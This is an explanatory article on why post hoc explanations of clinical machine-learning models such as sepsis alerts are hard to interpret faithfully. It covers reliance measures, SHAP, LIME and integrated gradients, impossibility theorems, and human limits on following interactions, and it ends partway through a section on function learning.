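# Why Machine Learning Explanations Are Hard to Absorb, and What This Means for Trust and Overreliance in Clinical Decision Support

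## Models, explanations and reliance: the basic terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular patient. Some systems only add up points for abnormal vital signs, as nurses once did on paper. Others use machine learning, in which a computer uses the records of past patients to work out how to turn measurements into a prediction. The resulting rule may combine dozens of measurements in ways that no short description captures. Developers often attach an explanation to such a prediction, hoping it will help the clinician judge when to follow the advice and when to overrule it. But people can misread an explanation, skip it, or find it persuasive when the advice is wrong.

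### From measurements to a risk

A model here is a function that takes a patient's measurements and returns a number, such as the probability of a dangerous infection in the next few hours. The developer chooses a general form with adjustable numbers, and a fitting procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs match what happened to past patients as closely as the form allows.

The simplest form is linear:

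score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a measurement, each w is a fixed weight, and b is a constant. If heart rate has a weight of 0.02, ten extra beats per minute add 0.2 to the score in every patient, whatever their age or temperature. Logistic regression, a standard tool of medical risk prediction, passes this sum through an S-shaped curve to give a result between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. The curve doesn't change the weights, so anyone with the weights and a calculator can reproduce every output. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes a 255-bed community hospital that screens all its inpatients with a logistic regression on six clinical variables.

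In a non-linear model, the effect of an input depends on its own level or on the other inputs. For example, both a high and a low temperature can be signs of severe infection, and no single weight on temperature can represent that. The effect of one input can also depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. A pulse of 100, for instance, is more worrying in a patient who takes beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, than in one who does not.

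The two families of non-linear model that matter most in medicine are tree ensembles and neural networks. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question depends on the answers before it, so the tree naturally includes interactions between inputs. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many such trees. In gradient boosting, one type of ensemble, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network computes weighted sums of the inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and repeats the process through several layers, each using the results of the one before. The owner of either kind of model could print out every number in it, but the model would still be hard to interpret because no single number gives the effect of an input such as heart rate.

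### A sepsis alert on the ward

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It is common and can be fatal, and its early signs look like those of many other illnesses, so hospitals have wanted to automate its detection. The US health-records company Epic Systems sells one widely used alert. Its first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which calculates a score from a list of weights. The second, from 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines the results of many decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the first. At the four health systems they studied, both versions gave every patient a score on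 the same scale, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network used in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, the software collects a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current medication, and the network estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the data differ too much from the training cases, the system marks the patient as indeterminate instead. If the risk crosses a threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the model's "top reasons". The nurse can respond that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately.

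The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work at that setting, only about one alert in five was correct, so a nurse who escalated every alert would mostly raise false alarms, but would miss patients with sepsis by dismissing them all. The top reasons are meant to help the nurse decide which alerts to escalate.

The US Food and Drug Administration also uses the term "clinical decision support" in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which programs are not regulated as medical devices. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software lets professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation.

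### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

There are two broad ways to give a clinician that basis. One is to use a readable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can inspect the model itself. Examples are a short points score and a sum of one-input curves, in which each input, such as temperature or pulse, has its own graph and the model adds up the values from the graphs. The curves can bend, so a readable model can be non-linear.

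The other way is to leave a complicated model as it is and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Most of these explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output. Three widely used methods, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, calculate these shares differently. For an image, the attribution is usually a heat map (or saliency map) of coloured regions laid over the picture. A newer kind of explanation, the chain-of-thought explanation, is a step-by-step rationale that a language model writes along with its answer.

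Researchers disagree about whether medicine should accept the second way at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build readable ones from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, which it defines as a model that is either too complicated for a person to understand or proprietary. By this definition, Epic's first sepsis model was a black box because it was proprietary, even though its form was about as simple as a model's can be.

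Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction (why did this patient score 78?), and a global one concerns the model as a whole (how does the score depend on blood pressure?). The two are nearly the same for a linear model, which applies the same weights to every patient, but they can differ widely for a non-linear model. Blood pressure may be the top reason for one patient's score and not be listed at all for another patient with the same score, and a clinician can infer little about a third patient from either list. Clinicians mostly see local explanations at the bedside.

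An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, while how convincing it is depends on the reader. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible causes of its poor performance. Suppose a patient's score rose mainly because a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. An explanation that pointed to fever and a fast pulse would convince almost any nurse, but it would be unfaithful. One that pointed to the antibiotic order would look odd but be far more useful, because it would show that the alert largely reflected a suspicion the doctor already had.

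Unfaithful explanations are hard for readers to catch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation and vice versa. A clinician who rejects advice because the explanation looks wrong may therefore be rejecting a correct answer.

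### Trust is a belief, reliance is an act

Trust is a person's belief about how dependable a system is, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A nurse who has little trust in a sepsis alert may still page the doctor every time it goes off, because ignoring one true alarm would be worse than raising several false ones. A doctor may trust the same alert but overrule it for a patient she knows well.

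What people say about relying on an AI system is only loosely related to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance and how often they followed the system's advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. This matters because clinical studies often measure trust with questionnaires. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one of the 57 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only six checked whether trust matched the system's actual performance (some studies did more than one of these). Strong and colleagues warn against treating a rise in stated trust as evidence that clinicians rely on a system when they should.

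More reliance is not better in itself either, since some of the advice is wrong. Four combinations are possible:

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is following wrong advice, especially when the person would have been right without it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. A common explanation for overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than available evidence that contradicts it.

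The table has a gap, which the words "above all" in the definition of overreliance hint at. If a clinician accepts wrong advice, the advice may have misled her, or she may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To separate these cases one has to know what she thought beforehand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because reliance leaves no trace there, and compute two shares from the rest:

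- *Relative AI reliance*, the share of one's own errors corrected by right advice: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the fraction in which the final answer is right.
- *Relative self-reliance*, the share of one's own right answers kept against wrong advice: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the fraction in which the final answer is still right.

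Ideal reliance would score 100% on both measures. Accepting all advice gives 100% and 0%, rejecting all of it gives 0% and 100%, and tossing a coin gives about 50% on each. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered on their own and then saw a language model's answers. They corrected 110 of their 171 wrong answers when the model was right (64.3%) and kept 31 of their 48 right answers when it was wrong (64.6%). The second figure is based on few decisions, and its 95% confidence interval is 51% to 78%.

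These measures require a record of the user's first answer, before the model's output is shown. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one, but hospital wards usually do not. For example, the COMPOSER alert appears when the nurse opens the chart, and nobody has recorded what she thought beforehand.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and a model answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. Alone, the clinician is right on 800 and the model on 900, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 720 patients (0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000), only the model is right on 180, only the clinician on 80, and neither on 20. They agree, rightly or wrongly, on 740 patients, and there the model's advice gives the clinician no reason to change her answer. The effect of the advice therefore depends on how she responds to it for the 260 patients on whom they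 disagree.

| What the clinician does when they disagree | Right, of the 180 only the model had right | Right, of the 80 only she had right | Total right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 80 | 800 |
| Tosses a coin | 90 | 40 | 850 |
| Scores 65% on both measures | 117 | 52 | 889 |
| Always accepts the advice | 180 | 0 | 900 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 180 | 80 | 980 |

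A clinician who scores 65% on both measures, close to the dermatologists' scores, gets 889 answers right. That is 89 more than she would get alone and 11 fewer than the model would get alone. She gets 28 patients wrong through overreliance and 63 through under-reliance. To match the model, she would need about 69% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall only if the person and the model together beat each of them separately. Her result doesn't meet that standard, even though she handled 169 of the 260 disagreements correctly.

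Cruder measures, such as how often her final answer matches the model's, would not capture most of this. Her answer matches in 885 cases, but another clinician could reach the same rate of agreement by accepting the model's advice at random in 56% of disagreements, and would get only about 856 patients right.

Assuming independent errors overstates how well the clinician and model can do together, since hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. If both were wrong on 60 patients instead of 20, with their separate accuracies unchanged, perfect discrimination would yield 940 correct decisions rather than 980, and the clinician would need about 78% on both measures to match the model.

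The kind of errors the model makes also matters. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are purely random, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to follow whichever party is better on average. In the example, that policy gives at most 900 correct decisions. The clinician can get the other 80 right only if she has some way to tell whether a disagreement is one of the 80 or one of the 180. An explanation is useful for her decision to the extent that it helps her do this.

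Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who sorted fake hotel reviews from genuine ones and earned a 12-cent bonus for each right answer. In medicine, the consequences of a mistake fall on someone other than the decision-maker. There is also little time to think. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* notes that guidelines stress starting antibiotics within an hour of the onset of septic shock, and Boussina and colleagues observe that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Clinicians often learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. The San Diego team counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had received at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, which nobody can know when the alert appears. At Lausanne University Hospital, Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-powered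 learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, report that specialists reviewed 1,043 suspected events and could classify about a third only as "possible sepsis". A clinician may therefore follow bad advice for a long time without finding out. Even so, 13 of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed held that the clinician remains responsible for the decision, although two pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly shape it.

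## Mathematical limits on short descriptions of non-linear models

A clinician who disagrees with a model may want to know how her patient's measurements led to its output. For a linear model, the answer is short and exact. A model with 20 inputs has 20 weights and a constant, and these 21 numbers are enough to calculate any patient's score and the effect of changing any measurement.

Curvature alone adds little to the length of a description. A model that adds up 20 curves, one for each input, can be described with 20 graphs. Interactions make the description long because each one, such as that between pulse and beta-blockers, needs its own entry. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and 1,048,555 possible interactions across groups of every size from two to twenty (2²⁰, less the 20 single inputs and the constant). Each interaction takes one number when all the inputs are yes-or-no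 findings, but a single pair of measurements, such as pulse and temperature, takes a surface.

A fitted model rarely uses all the possible interactions. If each path through every tree in an ensemble has at most three splits, no interaction in the summed score involves more than three inputs, which leaves 1,330 possible interactions. That is still far too many to print beside an alert. How many interactions a person can handle at once is a separate question for laboratory studies.

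### A model with two findings

The smallest case has two yes-or-no findings, A and B. Suppose a model gives a risk of 5% to patients with neither finding, 10% to patients with either one alone, and 60% to patients with both. Let a and b be 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Then, in percentage points:

risk = 5 + 5a + 5b + 45ab

The 45 points come from the interaction between the two findings, and the percentage scale alone doesn't explain them. In a logistic regression without interactions, two findings that each raise the risk from 5% to 10% would together raise it to about 19%, far below 60%.

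Four numbers or one sentence can describe this model completely: either finding alone adds 5 points, and the second adds another 50. But a feature attribution gives one number for A and one for B, with none for the pair, so the method has to divide the 45 points that appear only when both are present between A and B by some rule.

### How LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients divide a prediction

LIME fits a small linear model to the behaviour of the large one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a model that predicts flu: the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. To produce such a list, the program makes altered copies of the case by switching some inputs off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the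 original. It then looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

f(z) is the large model's output for copy z, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original. Ω penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of inputs that g may use. The weights in g are the explanation.

A patient with both findings has only four possible copies, including the original, so the fit can use them all. The result depends on σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If σ is so large that all four copies count equally, each finding gets 27.5 points. With σ = 1 and ordinary straight-line distance, each gets about 38. As σ shrinks, the figure approaches 50 because the copy with neither finding loses its influence on the fit. Fifty points is the correct drop in risk when one finding is removed, but it poorly predicts the effect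 of removing both, since the risk can't fall by 100 points from 60%.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely, and that a linear fit may fail even locally if the model is highly non-linear around the case. They suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing the user the result.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The calculation starts from the output one would expect knowing none of the patient's values. It then reveals the values one at a time and credits each input with the change in the expected output. When inputs interact, the credit depends on the order, so SHAP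 takes the average over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

The Shapley values for a patient with both findings depend on the starting point. If the starting point is a patient with neither, adding A first gives A 5 points (from 5% to 10%) and B 50 (from 10% to 60%). Adding B first swaps the credits. Shapley values average the two orders, so each finding gets 27.5 points, and together they account for the 55 points between 5% and 60%. SHAP usually starts from the average output over a population instead. If half of all patients had finding A and half had finding B, independently, that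 average would be 21.25%, and each finding would get about 19.4 points for the same patient and model.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), so SHAP returns the weights in another form. For other models, the sum has a term for every set of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is over half a million terms per input. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Programs therefore work from a sample of the sets or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

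Integrated gradients suits neural networks, for which a computer can readily calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input. The slope at the patient's own values can mislead. If risk climbs with a measurement and then levels off, a patient on the plateau has a slope of zero, even though the measurement raised her risk. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the patient x:

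IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice this takes between 20 and 300 slope calculations. Suppose the formula above for the two-finding model also holds for values between 0 and 1. The slope for A is then 5 + 45b, which rises from 5 at the baseline to 50 at the patient's values, and its average along the line is again 27.5.

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input with the value 1, while Shapley values credit half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

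Both methods have uniqueness proofs. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that sum to the output, assign zero to an absent input, and never fall when a change to the model leaves an input's contribution the same or larger in every context. For integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new versions. These proofs establish which method fits a given list of axioms, but not that the axioms are relevant to a clinician's question.

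### The same attributions from different models

Now compare the two-finding model with an additive one in which each finding always adds 27.5 points.

| | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither finding | 5% | 5% |
| Risk with one finding | 10% | 32.5% |
| Risk with both findings | 60% | 60% |
| Shapley value of each finding, for a patient with both | 27.5 points | 27.5 points |
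| Change when a patient with both loses one | −50 points | −27.5 points |
| Change when a patient with neither gains one | +5 points | +27.5 points |

A clinician who takes 27.5 points to be the effect of a finding is right about the additive model and badly wrong about the interacting one, and she can't tell from the attributions which model she has. A value of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% with neither finding, 30% with A alone, 40% with B alone and 20% with both. For a patient with both, A has a Shapley value of zero, although A raises the risk by 20 points when B is absent and lowers it by 20 points when B is present.

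Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies two axioms:

- *Completeness*: the attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output over the baseline, which may be one reference case or a whole population.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a plain sum of one-input curves, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own curve were the entire model.

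SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. LIME in general does not, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Suppose a model's only input is temperature, and its output is 5% at a baseline of 37°C and 30% at the patient's 39°C. Completeness then gives temperature an attribution of 25 percentage points. At 39°C, the output could still be rising, have levelled off, or be falling after a peak at 38.5°C. The attribution is the same in every case, so it doesn't show what a slightly higher temperature would do. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because when a model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

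The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range the question is about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to include one that behaves in any chosen way near the patient and varies as needed elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet this second condition unless they are very small. Linear models don't, and for them attributions do recover the model's behaviour. The table's two yes-or-no findings can't vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the table is only an illustration. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

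Under these assumptions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the patient, some model in the family has both. This limits any rule that uses only the attribution to predict whether a higher input would raise the risk. If the rule outputs "raises" at least 80% of the time for every model in which the risk does rise, it must also output "raises" at least 80% of the time for some model in which the risk falls. In the theorem's notation, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the rule can do no better than guessing without looking at the model.

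This is a worst case over a family of models. The attributions for a hospital's one model may still track its behaviour well, but neither axiom guarantees it. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For a very simple family of one-input curves (axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution), they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve for 25% to 50% of models.

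They then trained neural networks on five small tabular datasets, including wine, credit approval and abalone data, and on three standard image collections. For each network, they tried to infer from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. The experiments suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in trained networks, not only in contrived functions. None of the data were clinical, however, so medical models need their own audits.

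This mistake occurs in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment changes patients' survival.

### Running the model again

The simplest way to learn what the model would output without finding A is to remove A from the input and run the model again. For the patient with both findings, this gives an exact answer of 10%. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, 20 further runs give the effect of changing each input alone, and another 190 give the effect of changing each pair.

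Measuring a non-linear model takes more runs because its output could jump anywhere within a range. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit on how steeply the output can change and calculate how many random queries are needed. In their example, about 20,000 queries test whether changing ten inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never reports it when the model's output is constant. For a single input, their formula gives five queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so brute force works best for narrow questions. Even so, 20,000 runs may be practical. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree ensemble in less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

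Repeated queries can do better than attributions here because they directly measure the behaviour in question, whereas an attribution mixes it with the model's behaviour all the way to the baseline. But changing one input while holding the others fixed can produce a patient unlike any in the training data, such as one with a very low systolic and a normal mean blood pressure, and the model's output for that patient may mean little. Queries also show only how the model responds to changes in its inputs. If the predicted risk falls to 10% when A is deleted from the record, treating A would not necessarily lower the patient's actual risk.

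Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that, in general, no single attribution method can both show users a limited change to the inputs that would alter a decision and be robust, meaning that similar cases get similar attributions. Suppose a decision would be reversed if a measurement moved far enough either up or down. Just below the midpoint between the two thresholds, the shorter way is down, and just above it, the shorter way is up. An attribution that varies smoothly from one to the other has to pass through zero, where it points neither way. One remedy that Fokkema and colleagues discuss is to return several attributions, which in this case would show both routes.

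### The length of a complete description

Attributions are only one form of explanation. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves a limit that doesn't depend on the form. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function, and treats an explanation as a function that gives an output for every input. His complexity gap theorem states that if the explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. This is because if they never differed, the program for the explanation would also compute the model, and the model would be no more complex than its explanation.

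A model that gives a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no inputs is equivalent to a table of 1,048,576 answers, one for each possible combination of inputs. There are far fewer short programs than possible tables, so a complete description of nearly any such table needs a program of about a million bits, or some 130,000 characters of plain text. But training doesn't choose tables at random, so a model that has learned a few regularities in the data may have a much shorter description than its stored parameters suggest. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

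The theorem guarantees an error on only "at least one input", which could mean one patient in a million, and the error could be trivially small. Rao also shows that, for a given complexity, the best explanation of the model's behaviour near one case has, on average, no greater a worst-case error than the best explanation of the whole model. This gives some support for explaining one prediction at a time.

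Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the model's performance into the account. They prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. Roughly, and leaving out small correction terms, their inequality is

average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the true output

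Surprise is low when the model gives the true output a high probability. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the true output from the input. An exact description of a good model can be used to produce the true outputs, with surprise measuring how much correction is needed. So if the outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the description has to be long.

The result depends on how Suzuki and Wang define faithfulness and interpretability. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. They use length as a proxy for interpretability, which is reasonable because nobody can take in an extremely long text. A long but repetitive explanation doesn't avoid the limit, because a shorter text could describe the repetition.

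However, complexity here refers to the output once the input is given. Whether a patient has sepsis is a yes or a no, which takes about one bit to write down, so the bound places almost no constraint on explanations of a sepsis alert. By this definition, "the risk is 78%" is a completely faithful explanation of the alert for that patient, because it fixes both output probabilities, though it would not help a nurse who wanted reasons. The bound is a real constraint for systems with long outputs, such as a language model that drafts a discharge summary, or if a network's internal states count as part of what needs explaining.

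*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) measures interpretability by computing time instead of description length. One class of models counts as more interpretable than another if post hoc questions about its members take less computation to answer. On the standard but unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, linear and tree-based models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. Whether linear or tree-based models are more interpretable depends on the question. These results apply to whole classes, so a small network may still be easy to query.

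### Correlated inputs

Many medical measurements rise and fall together, which complicates even a simple ranking of the most important inputs. For example, C-reactive protein and the white cell count both tend to rise with inflammation. Two models trained on the same records could predict equally well even if one relies more on C-reactive protein and the other more on the white cell count. A single ranking used for both models that places one marker above the other must be wrong for one of the models.

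Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of inputs can match what each model relies on, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of inputs. The theorem assumes that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. If two inputs are interchangeable, a retrained model is equally likely to rank either one first. Caraker and colleagues argue that opposite rankings are unavoidable when training treats the correlated inputs alike and involves some randomness. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

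They avoid this limit by no longer requiring the ranking to order every pair of inputs. They train several models, average the attributions, and report a tie where the data don't separate two inputs. With 25 or more models, they report, fewer than 1% of rankings flip. However, the averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to learn, not the particular model that produced the alert a nurse is looking at. A hospital that runs a single fixed model can have a ranking faithful to that model, but problems arise when the vendor retrains the model and the top reasons change order, or when staff mistake the order for a fact about the disease.

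Correlation also makes linear models harder to read, which weakens the contrast between a short list of weights and an unmanageable number of interactions. If two measurements always rise and fall by the same amount, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 5 and −4 (up to a constant), but the second pair makes one measurement look protective. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that when a model predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. The sign can change because these factors affect both the risk of flu and, often, the decision to vaccinate.

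Lipton's other objection is that a model can be too large to follow. If a transparent model is one that a person can work through in reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of inputs is not transparent, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues also doubt that any user can understand a prediction to which hundreds of inputs contribute, even if the user can see every weight.

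The list of weights is still exact. A weight of −4 correctly gives the change in the score when that input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In real patients, the other inputs change too, so a clinician who reads the weight as a description of what happens in patients will be wrong. A linear model's weights always describe it completely, but whether anyone can understand that description depends on how many inputs there are and how they are related. A short points score is therefore easier to understand than a linear model with 500 laboratory values.

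### From "not completely" to "not at all"

These theorems still allow useful explanations of non-linear models, because an explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole model, and different questions about a model can be answered with different sets of numbers. Rao's result and that of Suzuki and Wang concern explanations that match the model exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a complete and linear attribution guarantees nothing about a model's local behaviour, but their paper also gives other ways to learn about that behaviour. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

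A partial explanation can answer one question about a model exactly while leaving out almost everything else about it. For example, Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors, so a nurse might want to know whether an alert would still have fired without the antibiotic order. Running the model once more with that order removed would give her a yes or a no.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, reviewed the mathematical definitions of good explanations and likewise conclude that different tasks call for different properties. A patient who wants to lower a cardiac risk needs a short list with no false entries, because she may act on each one. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can tolerate false entries and a much longer explanation, since she can weed out the errors and would rather not miss anything. They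 also note that faithfulness and brevity often conflict, so a designer has to know the task before deciding how much of either to give up.

But the nurse can ask about the antibiotic order only if she knows that the model uses it. Developers show a general list of top reasons partly because they can't predict what each user will need to know. A narrow answer is also easy to overinterpret. "The alert would not have fired without the antibiotic order" is true of the model but doesn't establish whether the patient has sepsis. It helps the nurse decide whether to escalate only if she also knows something the model lacks, such as that the doctor ordered the antibiotics as a precaution before surgery.

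## Laboratory studies of how much of a model people can take in

An exact description of a model can still be more than a reader can follow. Psychologists have measured roughly how complex a statistical interaction can get before this happens. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, asked people to interpret bar graphs of interactions by completing an unfinished description to match each set of graphs. Interactions suit this purpose because the effect of each variable depends on the others, so people can't easily split the problem into smaller ones and have to consider all the variables together.

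In a medical example, the statement "A fast pulse adds more to the risk in patients who take beta-blockers" relates two variables. Adding "This difference is greater in patients over 80" brings in a third, and "but only in those without a fever" a fourth. Many readers will have to read the full statement twice. If each variable has two levels, a bar graph needs four bars to show a two-way interaction, 16 for a four-way interaction and 32 for a five-way interaction.

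Halford and colleagues tested how well people could interpret graphs of interactions between variables. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The researchers put the limit at about four variables. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that the 30 participants were academics and that their confidence fell along with their performance. One commented at the four-way level, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The sample is small, but academics have presumably had more practice with graphs than most people, so the limit is unlikely to be much higher for everyone else.

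The limit applies to one interaction at a time. A person could follow any single interaction in a tree ensemble restricted to three-way interactions, but the ensemble may contain hundreds of them.

Practice can change what counts as one variable. Research on working memory also finds a capacity of about four items, but an item can be a chunk, a group of things someone has learned to treat as one. For example, some doctors use the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. A doctor who thinks in terms of this index has one variable to consider where a layperson has two. But the index helps her follow a model only if the model combines heart rate and blood pressure in a similar way. Otherwise she has to consider them separately again. Expertise therefore helps more with interactions doctors already know about than with new ones found by fitting a model to data.

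### Learning a rule from cases

Clinicians rarely get a written description of a model's interactions. They see one patient, one score and perhaps one list of reasons at a time, and any general idea of how the model works has to come from those cases. Function-learning experiments are closer to this situation. Participants guess an output from one or more inputs, see the right answer, and try again with new inputs.

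People learn rising straight-line relationships fastest. When they guess beyond the range they practised on, they tend to continue in a straight line. This habit would mislead a nurse who had seen sepsis alerts only for patients with normal or high temperatures. She would expect a very low temperature to lower the score, but a non-linear model may well give a higher one.

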